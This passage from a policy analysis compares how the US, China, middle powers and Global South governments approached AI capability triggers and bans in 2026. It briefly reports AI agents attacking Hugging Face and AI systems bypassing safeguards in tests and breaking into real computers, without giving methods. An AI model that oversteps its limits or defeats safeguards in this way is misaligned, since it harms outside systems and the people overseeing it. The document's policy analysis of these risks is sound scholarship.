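Trump said that day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he didn't want to share its technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He said the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", which is longer than most outside estimates. His concern with relative gains makes it unlikely that Washington would share technology in return for Chinese restraint, the bargain that Stafford and Trager recommend.

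Bessent was more specific in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the channel was for the two sides to alert each other to "serious AI incidents", according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), but he did not define the phrase.

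### The Shenzhen meeting

The new chip rules came out three days before the leaders met again on 19 November, and Beijing had threatened to retaliate. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued that China badly needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and saw Trump as its best hope, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. This may partly explain Xi's friendly tone on AI.

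In the Chinese summary of the meeting, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) attributes this statement to Xi alone. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability".

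Trump had rejected global regulation at the summit, but after the talks, on 20 November, he said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, but VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement.

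The public record from the two summits can be sorted by who made each claim and in what form:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Both governments' statements |
| AI dialogue | Agreed, to meet by November | Agreed, to meet in November | Both governments' statements |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Xi still spoke of "artificial intelligence" in November | White House statement |
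| Human control of AI in general | Bessent expected talks on keeping human judgement in command | Xi called for it in September and November | Chinese summary and American speech |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen | Fu had called for it in September | Bessent's interview |
| "Joint guardrails" | Agreed in Shenzhen | Xi called for coordination on safety risks | Trump's press conference |

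Bessent also described the military understanding in different ways within one interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the other two might not.

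A human can also be involved without deciding very much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He said that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. In the United States, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the use of AI and drones.

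China probably conceded little in the understanding. Fu had told the Security Council two months earlier that humans should keep the final decision, and the ban on autonomous weapons that China supports is very narrow. The understanding is somewhat more notable for Washington, because its officials had spent the autumn rejecting international limits on AI. Bessent explained the exception by saying that the rule had "nothing to do with competition". This suggests that the administration can accept a mutual limit that doesn't threaten the American lead.

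### A channel without a threshold

None of these arrangements is a capability trigger. The incident channel comes closest, because a specified kind of event is supposed to lead to action, but neither government has published a threshold at which it must use the channel. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Washington might have considered it a domestic crime or a serious AI incident, and the public terms don't settle which. Each government can apparently decide for itself whether to use the channel.

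Even with a precise definition, the channel would fall well short of a capability trigger, because it applies after something has already gone wrong and calls for a warning to the other side, not a halt. The understanding on military decisions limits how armed forces use AI, at any level of capability, but does not limit what their laboratories may build.

The United States and China both accepted a channel that each controls, which is consistent with claim 2, that frontrunners accept triggers they expect to control. The support is weak because a government gives up very little by agreeing to make a telephone call when it chooses. China also accepted the same terms from second place, so the arrangement is little evidence of how a state's rank affects its choice.

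The planned exchange on testing may matter more. If the two governments measured dangerous capabilities in the same way, they could later agree on a level at which both would stop. They could compare methods without revealing how close their own models were to that level. Trump has said he is open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A halt at the frontier could easily destroy that much value at the companies whose lead he wants to protect.

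## The European Union and other middle powers

Washington and Beijing have not set a level of AI capability at which they would have to consult each other. On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint statement on frontier AI, signed by leaders from several continents, that asked for one. This is a capability trigger, although a weak one, whereas according to claim 3 middle powers should prefer a prohibition.

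### Who signed the September call

News reports give different totals for the statement's signatories, partly because some count leaders and others count countries. The official text, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has 22 signatories. One is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission, and two are Finland's president and prime minister. That leaves 20 countries, the same total as in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. Either another country had joined or the count included Finland twice. The statement remained open to new signatures, so the total depends on the date.

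Eight of the 20 countries are EU members, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others include Canada, Australia, Singapore, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) noted.

Støre recruited some of the signatories by text message. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied within ten minutes that his country would join. Leaders and their aides told the reporters that Washington was reluctant to address the risks of a technology that drives American growth and share prices. Carney had also proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits.

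### Tests, incident reports and a meeting of states

The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by qualified outsiders who have enough access to judge the risks. "Mandatory" is an odd word because the leaders address the request to companies and do not promise laws to compel them. Giving outsiders access would change more than a testing requirement, which a company can impose on its own staff without any government's involvement.

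Governments would coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. The channel that Washington and Beijing announced later that week would carry similar warnings, but only between the two. The leaders also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, and they don't want stronger oversight to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

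In their last request, the leaders ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This trigger would require only a meeting, and development could continue during and after it unless the states agreed otherwise. The statement is not binding and names no thresholds, which governments would still have to negotiate, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It also leaves unclear who would measure a model's capabilities and whether its developer would have to cooperate.

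Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants and can report a violator to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency with the same powers could embarrass either country over a violation but couldn't force it to stop.

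The statement contains no ban, pause or moratorium. The closest it comes is the principle that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The leaders attach no rule to this principle, though a lawyer might argue that it forbids building a system nobody can control. Xi Jinping has endorsed much the same principle without offering to stop any AI development.

This counts against claim 3, and it is better evidence than a UN vote because the leaders wrote the text themselves and could have included a ban. The idea was available to them, since the Statement on Superintelligence had been public for eleven months, and more than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

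Some of these governments may want more than they asked for, though, because a statement written to attract many signatures usually contains only what the most cautious signatory accepts. Opinion within a country can also differ from its leader's. Some Canadian lawmakers want a treaty that bans superintelligence, while Carney signed a text that does not call for one.

Singapore has suggested a format that could accommodate either design. Six days after the call, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should consider "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards", modelled on the approach to climate change. The climate convention of 1992 set a general aim and left binding targets to later agreements. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports the speech and says the institution in the September call sounds like the "globalist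 scheme of control" that Donald Trump had rejected. Claim 2 predicts that a frontrunner would dislike a trigger run by others, but Washington rejects global governance of AI in general.

### Bans and thresholds in EU law

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the call overlooks a quicker remedy. He argues that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the American government could now enforce existing European legislation and laws against hacking. He expects the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would soon end irresponsible behaviour, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

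The main European law on the subject is the AI Act of 2024, which combines bans with a threshold. The bans cover certain uses of AI, however capable the system is, so a developer could build superintelligence without breaking any of them. For example, companies may not scrape photographs indiscriminately from the internet to build face-recognition databases, and employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The bans have applied since February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

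For the most capable models, the Act uses computing power as a rough measure of capability. If training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", though the developer can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate models below that level. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking its safeguards), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but it does not have to stop training. The MIRI draft treaty would forbid most training above a tenth of the EU's threshold.

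Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had powers to enforce these duties. It can:

- demand documents and information from the developer;
- evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary;
- require the developer to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found;
- require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU;
- fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

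OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a month after these powers took effect. If the Commission had found Astra's safeguards too weak, it could have restricted the model in Europe. Few other governments have that power over an American product. But OpenAI could still have sold Astra elsewhere and trained its successor. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it doesn't cover systems used only for military or national security.

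The Act is stronger evidence of the EU's preferences than von der Leyen's signature in September, because it binds companies and the legislators could have banned a class of models. They banned practices they thought violated people's rights, but chose duties for the most capable models. They made that choice more than two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so they might choose differently today. Industrial interests also influenced them. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the underlying models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral.

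### Britain's four guardrails

Britain did not sign the September call, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, which consists of senior members of parliament, that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" as AI moved towards systems that could build themselves without human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails on which he wants international agreement:

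- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham hopes to turn these guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" during the G20 presidency. Read strictly, the first guardrail would forbid any system that people couldn't correct, which would come close to banning superintelligence as long as nobody knows how to control it. Burnham did not propose that reading or ask for a halt. Unlike the September signatories, he named a dangerous capability, self-improvement without human direction, but he didn't say what governments should do if a system reached it.

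The British budget provided another £500 million for measures that include testing frontier AI and defending schools, hospitals and councils against cyberattacks. Britain bears this cost but also benefits from rules that depend on testing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argues that privileged access to models helps British security and growth, and reports that an AI assurance industry of more than 12,500 people has formed around the AI Security Institute. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. If developers stopped building frontier models, the institute would have fewer new ones to examine.

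### France and the Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron wants France to compete at the frontier and help oversee it. At the G7 summit in June, shortly after Washington made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreigners, he said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist". He urged the United States to share its best models and promised more money for French AI companies so that France would not fall behind if cooperation failed, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026).

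Like China, France therefore has more reason to oppose an immediate freeze than a ban on superintelligence. Macron has not publicly drawn that distinction. He told the G7 that democracies ultimately wanted to keep advanced systems away from authoritarian governments, an aim that would make an agreement with China harder.

On 9 November Macron announced the Paris Call for AI Safety after an online meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers. Its corporate signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that, under the call, developers are to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, support independent evaluations, and develop ways to shut models down when necessary. The evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and results that aren't sensitive would go in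 a public directory.

The Paris Call is not a capability trigger. A shutdown mechanism is useful only if somebody has the authority and the duty to use it. The published accounts mention no threshold for a shutdown, and the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

It also added only one country to those that had signed in September:

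| Government | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain | Signed | Signed |
| France | Did not sign | Signed |
| Germany, Australia, Singapore | Signed | Not among the first signatories |
| European Commission | Signed | The EU had no official representative at the meeting |
| Britain, Japan | Did not sign | Took part but did not sign |
| United States | Did not sign | The Treasury secretary took part but did not sign |

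### Why they want oversight

Fear of dependence on American companies is the easiest motive to document. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament in August that Dutch and European users had lost access to Anthropic's models in June because of an American decision in which Europe had no say. In a motion days after the cut-off, Dutch members of parliament Klos and Dassen (2026) proposed that their government take the lead, with European partners, in creating the conditions for frontier models of their own. The Government of the Netherlands' *international strategy for safe and responsible ai transition* (2026) combines cooperation on safety with stronger European AI capacity. The European Commission plans AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres.

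These governments asked for access to American models and are trying to build their own. If they mainly wanted to freeze the gap, as claim 4 suggests, they would have reason to ask the United States to stop. Even von der Leyen, who signed the September call, told the G7 in June that it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best models. A ban would keep Europe from falling further behind but also deny Europeans the benefits of better systems, whoever built them.

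The wish to protect local AI companies explains less. France has Mistral and did not sign in September, but Canada has Cohere and Germany has Black Forest Labs, and both countries signed. So did Iceland and Moldova, which have no comparable developer. Singapore's interest is more like Britain's. Its AI safety institute develops tests, and its digital minister welcomed OpenAI's attention to the institute's work, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

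Alliances with Washington did not stop governments from signing either. Eleven of the 20 countries belong to NATO, and Australia is also an American ally. These alliances may still have kept the requests modest, and they might explain why Britain and Japan signed neither text. Britain had also joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit declaration in February 2025. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that in June the G7 discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models despite the new restrictions. A government that hopes for such access has good reason not to demand a ban that Washington would reject.

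Belief in the risk best explains the timing. The September signatories cited AI systems that had bypassed safeguards during tests and broken into real computers, and Støre said that warnings from AI companies had prompted the initiative. Burnham spoke after briefings from the AI Security Institute and conversations with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Norway and Britain had apparently fallen no further behind in the race since that spring, but the evidence of danger had grown. Alarm probably made these governments act, while their need for American models discouraged them from asking anyone to stop.

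### Market access as leverage

Countries without frontier developers still have customers that those developers want. Under one proposal, these countries would let companies sell only models that have passed an independent safety test, which would turn the September request for testing into law. The EU has partly done this. The Commission can order a model off the market, but developers don't need its approval before releasing one.

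An example with invented numbers suggests how much this leverage could achieve. Suppose a developer earns a quarter of its revenue in the participating countries, and the test delays its sales there by three months. The delay costs it about 6 percent of a year's revenue, which it would probably accept to keep the market. Suppose instead that the same governments demand a three-month halt to training. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival would lose half its lead if the rival kept training at the same speed, so it might prefer to give up the market. Governments can therefore probably use access to their customers to obtain tests and incident reports, but not a long halt.

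Governments may also be reluctant to carry out the threat. In June Macron was pleading for more access to American AI, even though he understood that American companies need foreign buyers and warned that nobody would buy their AI if Washington could shut it off at any moment. A government that blocked a model with strong cyber abilities could also deprive its own defenders of the best tool for finding flaws before attackers do.

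A sales test would miss some of the most dangerous systems too. A company could keep a model off the market and use it internally to build its successor, the situation that worries Burnham. Open-weight models are also hard to keep out of a market.

The Netherlands has another source of leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so restricting exports of these machines could slow both leaders. Dutch governments have so far used this leverage against China, in cooperation with Washington. Using it against the United States as well would endanger the alliance, and chipmakers could keep using their existing machines for years.

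### Acting without the two leaders

Sceptics object that none of this will work without the United States and China. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, but only if both countries take part. The objection is right about a halt, because twenty countries can't prevent superintelligence by agreeing among themselves not to build it when the leading developers are elsewhere. Two-player models of the race leave these countries out altogether.

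The objection is weaker for testing and incident reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call even though the US government did not, so middle powers can make some arrangements directly with companies. Such promises are voluntary, and a company can drop them, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, but the EU can make some of them binding for models sold in Europe, including Chinese ones.

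Middle powers could also prepare the measurements that a later agreement would need. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, and Japan and Singapore have institutes of their own. If these institutes agreed on how to test for a dangerous capability, Washington and Beijing could adopt a method that neither had written. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes growing recognition among middle powers that they need to cooperate. But a common threshold would require states to measure the same thing, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that they could take different approaches to monitoring models.

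## Global South governments and requests for a ban at the UN

Most UN members have no company near the AI frontier, so a ban on superintelligence would not require them to close anything. Claim 3, that states further back in the AI race prefer bans to triggers, should hold for them if it holds anywhere. They had a chance to ask for a ban in September 2026 at the General Debate, where almost every member speaks. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from only five statements four years earlier. Days before the session opened, Secretary-General António Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

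### What 18 governments asked for

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects remarks by eleven governments outside China and the Western AI powers. Another seven, which bring the sample to 18, appear in The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) and IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN*. The table groups the governments by their main request. Pakistan's remarks come from that week's Security Council meeting on AI, and most of the others come from the General Debate.

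| Main request | Governments |
|---|---|
| Ban or halt | None |
| Slowdown | Pakistan |
| Oversight or common rules | Barbados, Belize, Brazil, Japan, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey |
| Access, capacity or national models | Bangladesh, Cameroon, Democratic Republic of Congo, India, Laos, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Less regulation or less alarm | Argentina, Nigeria |

Some governments would fit in two rows. South Africa, for example, wanted both more technological development in Africa and an African role in writing the rules. But none of the 18 belongs in the first row.

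Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but insisted that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He worried that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control who gets the technology. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, rejected a halt as unrealistic because of superpower rivalry and commercial incentives. "The genie is already out of the bottle," he said, according to Yeni Şafak's *Singapore at UN warns AI outpacing safeguards amid global risks*. He asked instead for rigorous testing and clear limits on autonomous systems.

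Turkey wanted the most formal instrument, a UN convention on AI. The National's *ChatGPT and Anthropic chiefs tell UN that humans must be centre of AI decisions* (2026) reported that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan urged governments to speed up work on one. A convention could contain a ban, but Erdoğan spoke only of "a common international legal framework". By contrast, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies that use AI agents.

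The sample covers only 18 of the 128 speeches that mentioned AI, and journalists chose the remarks. If six of the 128 had asked for a ban, even a random sample of 18 would have missed all six about four times in ten.

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, so it would have had every reason to publicise a government that endorsed it. On 24 September, in *Statement*, its president Anthony Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' "calls for pacing, coordination, and capacity-building" and said that more was needed. In its summary of the week, the institute names Guterres, Emmanuel Macron and Finland's Alexander Stubb but does not report that any of them asked for a ban. Aguirre himself asked every country to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI that improves itself, and to license systems before companies develop them. The debate had several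 days left, so a later speaker could have gone further than the leaders he was responding to.

Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" and a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. In the same speech he said killer robots "must have no place in our future". He has repeatedly called for a ban on autonomous weapons, so he probably deliberately chose milder wording for frontier AI.

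In 2021, the UN's human rights office asked governments to ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law, and to suspend the sale and use of systems that put those rights at high risk (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). Like the bans in the EU's AI Act, these measures would restrict uses of AI, not its capability.

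### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners published in September 2025 as the General Assembly opened, asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. It says that "clear and verifiable red lines" are needed to prevent "universally unacceptable risks", as quoted in Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025).

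More than 200 people signed the call for "red lines" on AI, including ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. They signed as individuals, and a former head of state can't commit a government to anything.

A red line can be an outright ban, such as a rule that AI may never launch nuclear weapons, or a capability trigger, such as a rule that developers must stop once a model can copy itself to other computers. According to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025), the Call's signatories wanted their red lines to build on and enforce existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments. The best-known of those commitments, made in Seoul, rely on thresholds, so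 the Call was closer to a trigger than the Statement on Superintelligence, which followed a month later.

Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Red Lines Call, presented it to the Security Council the week it came out. The Call asked governments for an agreement by the end of December, but they did not negotiate one. Neither the US–China incident channel nor the White House Accord sets a red line for frontier AI, and the September 2026 call by Norway, Finland and others leaves its thresholds for later negotiation.

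### Brazil's complaint about concentrated power

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was among the harshest critics of the AI industry in the General Debate. He said a handful of technology companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its scientific panel on AI. He added that failing to regulate them would be an "unforgivable historical omission".

He objects to who holds the power. Regulation or spreading the technology more widely could address that, but a freeze that left the same companies with the best models would not. Brazil is willing to ask for binding limits. In November, it was one of the seven states that proposed formal treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons.

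### India and the capability gap

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first summit held in the Global South in a series that began in Britain. Guterres told the delegates that the future of AI should not be up to a few countries or "the whims of a few billionaires" (UN India, 2026). He also set a target of $3 billion for spreading AI's benefits to more countries, which he said was less than 1 percent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026).

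In September India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the General Assembly that each nation had the right to develop its own models in line with its own goals. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, says India has consistently argued that governance must not become a way to freeze the capability gap. This is the opposite of the motive in claim 4, where states that are further behind support bans to freeze the gap. India's argument also resembles its objection to the nuclear treaties.

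"Duopoly" is the newspaper's word, and the Indian government has been more guarded. India did not sign the September call and has stayed out of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, but it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology and supply chains. The Tribune recommends that India use its position between the two powers to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing settle the terms and present them to everyone else. If India took this advice, it would be trying to influence the trigger, much as a frontrunner would under claim 2, although it is far behind both powers.

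### African governments

African leaders also spoke mostly about dependence. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Assembly that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide". She supported a UN fund for building AI capacity and pointed out that AI infrastructure needs minerals such as cobalt, which her country mines. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also mentioned the continent's minerals and wanted African countries to process more of them at home. Minerals give these countries some leverage over the AI industry, as ASML does for the Netherlands, but the two ministers used it to argue for a larger share of the industry.

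Nigeria was the most hostile to talk of danger. Its vice president, Kashim Shettima, said that "we refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", and that AI could transform healthcare, education and farming as well as wage war. Two years earlier, in Seoul, Nigeria had joined the plan to identify thresholds for severe risks. These positions are compatible because most useful AI would stay below such thresholds, but the government that gave this speech seems very unlikely to sponsor a ban.

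The World Bank gave African governments reason for hope in August, when it suggested that AI could bring developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they acted quickly on electricity, internet connections and skills. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was much more restrained, estimating in July that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4 percent over ten years under the right circumstances.

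These priorities predate the alarming incidents of 2026. The African Union's continental AI strategy of 2024 is subtitled *Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity*. According to Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*, Malawi used the 2025 General Debate to ask for a global framework that would make AI ethical and accessible to all nations, and Egypt wanted developing countries to have more access to the technology. The incidents seem to have made more governments talk about AI without much changing what African governments ask for.

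Kenya and South Africa went further than most by signing the September 2026 call. In doing so, they asked for a capability trigger, though one that would only convene a meeting. The call's language on access to AI's benefits probably made it easier for them to sign.

### BRICS and the Group of 77

Groups of developing countries have put similar priorities into agreed texts. China drafted a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote in July 2024. A year later, the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro. They wanted the UN to have the central role in AI governance and developing countries to get access and training. Neither text sets a capability level at which developers should stop.

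These texts are weak evidence of what a poor country would choose on its own. BRICS works by consensus, so it could not ask for a ban unless China and Russia agreed. The Group of 77, made up of more than 130 developing countries, usually negotiates together with China. In June 2026 Uruguay spoke for "the G77 and China" at a briefing by the UN's scientific panel, and the United Arab Emirates aligned itself with that statement, according to the UAE Mission to the UN (2026). Three months later the Emirates signed the September call without China, so belonging to the group evidently does not stop a government from asking for thresholds.

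A consultation before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals. Governments were the only type of participant to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first, according to IT-Online. The published ranking doesn't separate rich governments from poor ones, but it fits the contrast between the civil society groups that have demanded a moratorium and the governments that have not.

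### Why a state far behind may refuse a freeze, or want one

A country without its own frontier developer has to use American or Chinese models on foreigners' terms. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, said developing countries should not merely host data centres while others make the decisions about AI, IANS reported. A freeze could prolong this dependence. The training limits in the MIRI draft treaty, for example, would bar an Indian or Brazilian company from repeating the training runs behind today's leading models.

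India's objection to freezing the gap counts much more against a general moratorium than against a ban on superintelligence, which would let newcomers catch up to the limit. The governments in the sample, like China, have not publicly drawn this distinction.

A government might still want a freeze if it expected more harm than benefit from further development. Suppose that frontier AI would permanently raise a country's output by 4 percent, the IMF's figure for sub-Saharan Africa, but that a disaster would reduce it to nothing. Judged by expected output alone, the country does better under a freeze if the chance of disaster is above about 4 percent. The answer depends heavily on how much of the benefit reaches it:

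| Expected gain in output | Freeze is better if the chance of disaster is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0 percent |
| 1 percent | about 1 percent |
| 4 percent | about 4 percent |
| 100 percent | 50 percent |

A government that believes the World Bank's most hopeful scenario might be close to the last row. One that expects foreign companies to keep nearly all the gains is in the first or second row. The figures are illustrative, and they probably make a freeze look worse than it is. Part of the IMF's 4 percent presumably comes from existing AI, which people could keep using under a freeze. Most people would also consider extinction far worse than losing all economic output.

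Governments' beliefs about the danger matter just as much. Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* summarised the UN scientific panel's report as warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. A minister who takes "slight" to mean 1 percent would reject a freeze in the third row, but one who puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, as many AI researchers do, would accept it.

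By this reasoning, sharing AI more widely, as the Group of 77 asks, would give poor countries more reason to oppose a ban, because they would have a larger stake in further development. Shutting them out would have the opposite effect. When Washington made Anthropic withdraw two models from foreigners in June, it gave other governments a reason to want access of their own, but it also reduced what they would lose if frontier development stopped.

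The sums also leave out how likely a government is to get what it asks for. Belize has almost no chance of stopping an American company from training a model, but it might get some computing power or training places if it asks. China has already promised developing countries 5,000 training places. A government that privately preferred a ban could sensibly ask for access in public, so these speeches may understate support for a ban.

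In a bargain like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, poor countries might support limits on superintelligence in return for reliable access to less capable AI, which would also meet Dar's objection to gatekeeping. But the states that gave up nuclear weapons under that treaty mostly promised not to build weapons they didn't have, whereas an AI bargain would require the same countries to stop developing superintelligence and to share their less capable systems.

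### What the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue can propose

The General Assembly set up two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts were appointed in February 2026 to assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects on society. The Assembly asked the Panel for reports that inform policy without prescribing it. The Panel can therefore estimate how likely humans are to lose control of AI, or describe which capabilities would make that more likely, but it has no mandate to propose a ban or a capability trigger.

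The Panel has come close to that limit. In its preliminary report, published around the start of July, it warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD (2026). In its September account of the Hugging Face attack, it described existing safeguards as "unravelling". A reader could easily conclude that companies should slow down, but the Panel left that decision to governments.

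The Panel could become more important if states first agreed on a rule. It would be an obvious candidate to judge whether scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe, as the Statement on Superintelligence requires. It could also advise on whether a system had crossed a threshold. Both tasks would require governments to extend its mandate and give it access to unreleased models, which only the developers now have.

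The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, opened its launch meeting in September 2025 (Baerbock, 2025). According to the United Nations, Guterres told the Security Council that month that the two bodies would give every country "a seat at the table". The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027.

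A delegation can propose a ban at the Dialogue, but the Dialogue can't adopt one. Its co-chairs publish a non-binding summary of the discussion. At the first meeting, Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network for exchanging help with AI capacity, so the meeting's most concrete results concerned access. *AI at the UN*, by India's World, describes UN processes of this kind as non-binding but influential.

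When Guterres promoted the UN panel's "science-led governance" in New Delhi, the American delegation warned against centralised control, according to RTÉ's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that China takes part in the UN's work but also hopes to build an alternative set of institutions for AI. Small states have more reason than either power to prefer the UN, because each of them has a vote there.

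Any UN member that wanted a ban on superintelligence could, on its own, submit a draft General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, as supporters of the nuclear ban and of a treaty on autonomous weapons did. The limits of the two bodies therefore don't explain why governments have not asked for a ban. If a state did submit a draft, governments that have so far spoken mainly about access would have to vote for it, vote against it or abstain.
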